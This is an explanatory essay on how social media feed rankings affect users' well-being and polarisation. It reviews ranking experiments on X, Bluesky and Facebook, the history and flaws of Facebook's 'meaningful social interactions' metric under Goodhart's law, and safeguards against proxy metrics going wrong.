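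In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people who completed the study in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These made up about a tenth of people's feeds. One experiment moved them far down the feed, while a parallel one added more. After three days of baseline measurement and a week of changed feeds, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group.

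This study also shows why the timing of a question matters. In surveys that appeared in the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness 3.7 points lower. People shown more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. When people were asked after the experiment about their emotions over the whole week, neither difference was significant. The effects may have faded quickly, or people may not have remembered them.

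The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on engagement. ScienceBlog reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts engaged with a slightly higher share of what they saw, but spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, which is less welcome for a platform that depends on advertising.

Brady and colleagues (2026) had more control in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, because Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), they recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One group got an engagement-based feed, another got a chronological feed, and the third got a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific posters. The study was a Registered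 Report, so the journal *Nature* reviewed the plan before the experiment and the results afterwards. This makes it harder for researchers to change their outcomes, or for a journal to reject a study because it found no effect.

The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and toxic content than the chronological one, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky less when they used that feed. The diversified feed preserved their enjoyment of Bluesky, even though they rated its content as slightly less enjoyable. A platform that asked only about single posts would have missed this difference.

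The surveys in *Redesigning algorithms* don't include a general well-being scale. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers measure enjoyment by asking people whether using Bluesky is "positive and fulfilling" and whether they intend to keep using it. These questions measure satisfaction with an app, which is narrower than satisfaction with life. The researchers also planned their sample size to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, several times larger than the changes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

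The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes the shortest test, a study by Burton and colleagues. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading feeds of three posts. The researchers compared five rankings. A personalised feed of posts approved by a person's own political side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated it as more insightful. Bridging increased agreement in some cases, and a ranking designed to improve collective accuracy did improve it.

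The study shows that users can prefer a ranking when asked right away, even though it leaves them worse informed. It tested beliefs, not well-being, and showing people three posts in one sitting reveals little about the effects of months on a real platform. Still, on an objective list theory that includes knowledge, these people were worse off without knowing it. If the operator of the video app relied only on "worth your time" answers, it could also favor a ranking that users approve of but that leaves them worse off.

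### Why well-being might not have moved

The simplest explanation for the null result in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is that the treatment was weak. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked. Their phones showed the usual feeds. About half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the extension probably affected less than a tenth of what they saw. If effects grew in proportion to time, which nobody has shown, a true effect of 0.03 from changing a tenth of what people see could correspond to 0.3 from changing all of it. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, participants had agreed to use X only in a browser and averaged 44 minutes a day there.

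The treatment also lasted less than the experiment's six months. The first two rankings started in early September and the other three in October, and those that added posts started later on Facebook than on the other platforms. The final survey came in mid-January, after three to four months of treatment. The estimate also includes answers from the week before the election, when some people's Facebook feeds had been changed for only a week or two. Stray and colleagues note that users typically adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the January answers may well reflect the lasting effect. But effects on well-being that build up slowly could take longer to appear.

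The WHO-5 may have been the wrong measure, because it covers two weeks of life, including sleep, and a few better posts might not affect the answers. The narrower questions about experiences on the platforms did detect a change, and the in-feed questions on X detected changes in anger and sadness that a weekly survey did not. Stray and colleagues also tried in-feed questions, including one about anger, sadness or disgust, and found no change, but few people answered them.

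This argument has limits, because calling the WHO-5 insensitive assumes that there was an effect to detect. If a ranking makes people less angry for ten minutes but doesn't change how they feel over two weeks, a hedonist would count the ten minutes as a small gain. Someone who cares about how life goes as a whole could reasonably say that the WHO-5 correctly showed no improvement.

The remaining possibility is that rankings matter little to most people's well-being. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, and the study wasn't limited to desktop browsers. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to keep X on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made their views on some political issues more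 conservative. Neither that move nor the reverse significantly changed their well-being. The first comparison was imprecise, though, and its p-value implies that the algorithm could have lowered well-being by as much as 0.10 standard deviations. The reverse comparison was more precise and puts that limit at about 0.05.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. People who had moved to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts if they switched back. This may help explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect. Habits could also persist. If the seventeen-year-old has spent two years learning to open the app whenever she is bored, a better ranking might not change that in one term.

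The expected size of the effect also matters. The study that linked social media use to a fall in mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation examined use as a whole. A new ranking that undid a quarter of that fall would raise well-being by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment without a baseline survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.02. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not have detected an effect that small, so its null result is hardly any evidence against small benefits from the five rankings it tested, though it is fairly good evidence against large ones.

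Only a platform could easily run the larger test. It could change feeds on phones as well, and creators might start making different videos if the new ranking rewarded them. Stray and colleagues expect both changes to reduce polarisation further. That is plausible, but users' experiences might also worsen further, and nobody knows what would happen to well-being.

### When an average hides opposite effects

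Suppose the video app's new ranking raises adults' well-being by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers teenagers' by 0.20. If a fifth of users are teenagers, the average effect is

0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0

An experiment with a million people would correctly show no average effect even though teenagers, a fifth of users, were becoming worse off. Detecting the teenagers' loss takes only about 390 teenagers in each group, but a sample of all users would need nearly 2,000 people per group to include that many. The operator could recruit extra teenagers instead.

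The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a similar pattern when it tested knowledge of the news by asking participants to judge whether recent headlines were true or false. On average, the new rankings had no significant effect on scores (−0.024 standard deviations). But scores fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose by about 0.047 among Democrats. Chance could explain the rise, though almost certainly not the gap between the two groups, even allowing for the two dozen comparisons of this kind in the paper's supplement. Democrats made up 62% of the sample, so their small gain offset much of the others' larger loss.

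Democrats reported significantly worse experiences on the platforms, while the change for everyone else was small and could be due to chance. A company that wanted to please Democrats and one that wanted to keep Republicans informed would therefore have reason to worry about different results.

The same comparisons show no significant differences in the effect on well-being. The estimates are −0.015 for Democrats and +0.012 for others, and −0.018 for women and +0.013 for men. Detecting such a difference between two groups of equal size takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

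The effects may also differ more by age or past exposure to toxic content than by party or sex. All the participants were adults, so the experiment can't show how these rankings would affect a thirteen-year-old. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team also registered a comparison between people who saw a lot of toxic content before the experiment and people who saw little, but has yet to report it. That comparison may be more informative, because people whose feeds were already friendly had little to gain from a ranking that moves insults down.

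## How value measures go wrong after launch

A ranking can pass every test before launch and still go wrong later, because creators, users and the company adjust to it. In the best-documented case, Facebook began ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in 2018. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, quotes a former employee who says most of the documents are staff posts and comment threads, so a striking sentence may be one person's opinion and not the company's finding.

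### From research to points

Ginsberg and Burke, who both worked at Facebook, describe the research behind the change in *Hard Questions* (2017). In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In another study, people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, especially if they talked with close friends. Broadcasting updates to everyone wasn't enough. Collins, in *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook*, quotes Burke and Carnegie Mellon professor Robert Kraut, who found that well-being improved with messages that close friends had written for a particular person, but not with one-click feedback such as likes.

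The research supported only the narrow claim that personal words from close friends may do people some good. The effects were "all pretty small", according to Facebook's *Online or offline connecting with close friends improves well being* (2016). Later research has found mostly negligible links between well-being and social media use, whether people interact or only read.

Facebook also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives don't conflict as long as the interactions that are good for people also keep them active.

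Staff built the metric in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also predicted how many extra posts people would write after getting more feedback, using experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments. The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows:

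| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP, but otherwise the two accounts agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

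Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A job announcement that gets 30 likes and four comments of five words or more from friends scores 30 + 4 × 30 = 150 points. If an article about race starts a quarrel in which strangers write 20 comments of that length, it scores 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points. The article scores higher, and each insult of five words or more earns it 9 points, compared with 1 for a friend's like.

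### Where the definition was lost

Facebook staff lost the definition when they turned it into weights. Until then, the goal was still recognisably related to the research, although nobody was measuring well-being itself. The weights depended partly on how much extra posting each kind of feedback produced, which concerns Facebook's supply of posts. They rewarded a comment for its length, not its content. An emoji reaction got five points, although it takes hardly more effort than a like. Many people surveyed had put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added got the maximum.

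The surveys had also found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers reflect this, but too weakly to stop a long argument between strangers from outscoring a short exchange between friends. Litt, Zhao and colleagues later asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction (*What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*). The meaningful ones had some emotional, informational or tangible impact, which a word count can't detect.

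Outsiders could not easily see the change, because the public statements from which Stray reconstructed the metric described a survey panel, not the points. In the public announcement *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised more posts from friends and family, but also more news and videos "prompting lots of discussion". He said Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. That rule does not cover posts that get comments by making people furious, without asking for them.

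### What staff, publishers and parties saw

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. The clearest sign that a proxy has failed is that it rises while the people it is supposed to represent report no improvement.

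Facebook had the tools to notice the problem, so a lack of data can't explain what followed. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a panel of over a thousand people who rated their feeds every day, and broader daily surveys of tens of thousands of people.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the complaint that November and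 found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks. An analysis of 13 other popular publishers and sites found the same pattern.

Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative before the change to 80% negative after it. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its tone.

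The evidence from outside Facebook is suggestive at best. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* reported tracking data from NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reported that local Republican parties' posts got twice as many shares as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, but the researchers could not be sure that the algorithm was the cause. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but this period followed the clashes over Catalan independence.

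### Goodhart's law

Using a metric as a goal changes the metric's meaning. This is known as Goodhart's law, and Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* calls it a very general problem. It can happen in two ways, and Facebook's case probably involved both.

A measure that is a good sign for the average post can be misleading for the posts that score highest on it, which are the ones a ranking selects, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a person's feed can draw on 1,000 posts. Of these, 980 are ordinary and get five friendly comments each, and 20 start quarrels and get 40 comments each. Then 4,900 of the 5,700 comments, or 86%, are friendly, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that comments are a good sign. But if the feed shows the 20 posts with the most comments, it contains only quarrels.

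Publishers then see which posts spread and write more like them, so the pool itself contains more quarrels and the 86% starts to fall. Clementson (2026) focuses on this effect in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November. As people learn which messages ranking rewards, their posts gradually change what is available for anyone to see.

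Clementson uses this to explain why experiments can find little effect on people's opinions even if ranking does serious damage. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, some people got a different feed, but publishers had written the posts in both groups' feeds with the usual ranking in mind. If ranking did harm by changing what publishers wrote, that harm would have reached both groups, and comparing them would miss it. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the experiments could have missed such harm. The size of the harm is still unknown, and the best evidence from Facebook is still what publishers and political parties told the company.

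### Changing the weights

Facebook did change the formula, mostly in 2020 and 2021.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Every emoji reaction falls from five times the value of a like to four times |
| Spring 2020 | For political and health posts, Facebook cuts back a boost for comments and shares expected further down a chain of reshares |
| 2020 | Every emoji reaction falls to 1.5 times a like |
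| September 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, "love" and "sad" rise to two, and single-character comments stop counting |
| 2021 | Political posts no longer rise because someone is likely to comment on or share them |

The figures for reactions come from a *Washington Post* investigation, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Cunningham and colleagues describe the last change. Until September 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted 15 times as much as a like.

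Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post*'s framing misled readers, since engineers had to give the new reactions some weight and had reason to think they expressed stronger feelings than a like. This is partly right. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so most of the extra weight went to expressions of affection. But angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, so even a small total could do harm by promoting them. After the company cut the weight on "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity was unaffected. The change came 14 months after a proposal to cut the weight began circulating in July 2019.

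In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change for political and health posts to other kinds of content. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was supposed to be a proxy for users' well-being, but this condition protected the metric itself, even against a change meant to show users fewer false and divisive posts.

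Facebook disputes that it ignored its researchers. A spokeswoman told Metz that "significant" research had led to MSI, that the company had tested three strengths of it before launch, and that comments and shares had already counted in the ranking. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that some proposed fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem, and that research on social media and well-being is far from settled.

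Clegg is right that a company can take research seriously without adopting every proposal. But if uncertainty about well-being is a reason for caution, it should also have made Facebook cautious about ranking billions of feeds by a formula built in a month. Citing trade-offs is also a weak defence if the company uses the criticised metric to measure what would be lost by fixing it.

### Signs of failure on the video app

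Suppose the video app has ranked partly by predicted "worth your time" answers for a year. Its staff could look for the following signs.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The proxy rises but the outcome doesn't | Predicted worth improves every month, while next-day regret stays level or gets worse |
| Creators adapt to the measure | More and more videos end with a moving speech about time well spent, just before the survey appears |
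| People who answer differ from silent users | People who answer only after several reminders give lower ratings than those who answer at once |
| The meaning drifts | A "yes" used to go with low regret but no longer does, or does so only in some countries |
| The team keeps a metric after its reason has gone | Staff can say how much a proposal would lower the metric, but not whom that would hurt |

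Silent users are easy to overlook because a measure of interaction gives them no weight. If a thousand people dislike a quarrel they read and 20 others join in, Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric counts only the 20. A survey is better, as long as the operator keeps following up with people who have stopped answering or left the app.

What a metric measures can change even if its formula stays the same. Facebook gave the "haha" reaction the same weight everywhere, but a staff member pointed out in 2019 that people in Myanmar saw it as an insult on a post that wasn't a joke. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this made Facebook show them more posts of that kind. A metric can therefore need a separate check in each country and a new check whenever the app adds a button.

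A team's attachment to its metric is the hardest failure to correct. By early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Yet the company was still weighing fixes against their effect on MSI in 2020, and an undated internal post listed MSI among the "core growth metrics". The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that companies often tie promotions and bonuses to engagement, so a team may put its own bonuses at risk by admitting that its metric has stopped working.

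### Safeguards and their limits

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who don't get new features for a year or more. Comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect of the changes made in that time. Facebook had something like this. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal document about surveying a ranking holdout from 2018. Holdouts are expensive for small platforms, and even large platforms can run only a limited number at once.

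Holdout groups also do not measure the effect Clementson describes. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on producers. The video app's holdout group would watch videos by creators who had already adapted to the new ranking. The operator could instead keep the old ranking for everyone in one language, including creators, but that community may differ from the others in ways unrelated to ranking.

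Outsiders can sometimes construct a comparison after a change has been made. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which shouldn't be affected by changes aimed at news. This kind of study doesn't need the company's help and can show who lost reach, but it can't show whether readers were better off.

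Another safeguard is to pair each measure with one that would get worse if the first improved for the wrong reason. MSI could have been paired with, for example, the share of comments that recipients were glad to get. On the video app, "worth your time" could be paired with next-day regret or with sleep. The second measure must be strong enough to affect the ranking, however. Facebook cut the ranking scores of posts it judged harmful, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so they would stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

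The operator also has to decide in advance which of the two measures takes priority when they conflict. At Facebook, the teams responsible for reducing harm could propose changes, but a large enough drop in meaningful social interactions (MSI) could block those changes.

Repeated validation means checking every few months whether the proxy still matches what it stands for. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that the company was asking people who their close friends were and which posts were worth their time, and would continue to survey them as habits changed. This brought the ranking somewhat closer to the original research, which had been about close friends. But validation has the same weaknesses as the surveys it relies on, and a company that tries many proxies and keeps the best will overestimate how well it works, because its result was probably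 partly luck. One remedy, described by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, is to choose the best proxy on one half of the data and measure its performance on the other.

A review date makes a metric expire unless somebody argues for keeping it. Facebook nearly had one, since staff set weights for half a year at a time, but the reported revisions were about how many points each action should get. Even the decision on "angry" in July 2020 involved asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". A review is more useful if somebody outside the team that depends on the metric runs it and starts with the original reason for the metric. For the video app, that would mean asking each year whether teenagers regret their evenings less, and dropping the "worth your time" term if nobody can show that it helps.

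Finally, the people affected need a way to have the definition reconsidered. Stray's proposed process for building well-being into recommender systems begins by involving the affected community and ends by evaluating outcomes and adapting to them, though how best to involve people remains an open question. At Facebook, access depended on how important the person complaining was. Peretti could email a senior official, and leading Republicans met executives in June 2018 to complain about the ranking. Topix, a local forum site that lost 53% of its traffic in six months, had much less influence, as did users who said in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

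The operator of the video app could promise to investigate and publish an answer within, say, 90 days if any of its four groups presents evidence that the measure no longer fits that group's definition. Well-organised creators would use this route more than tired parents would, and some creators would use it only to regain lost viewers. The operator should also bring in a new random sample of parents and teenagers at every review, so that reopening the definition doesn't depend on who complains most.
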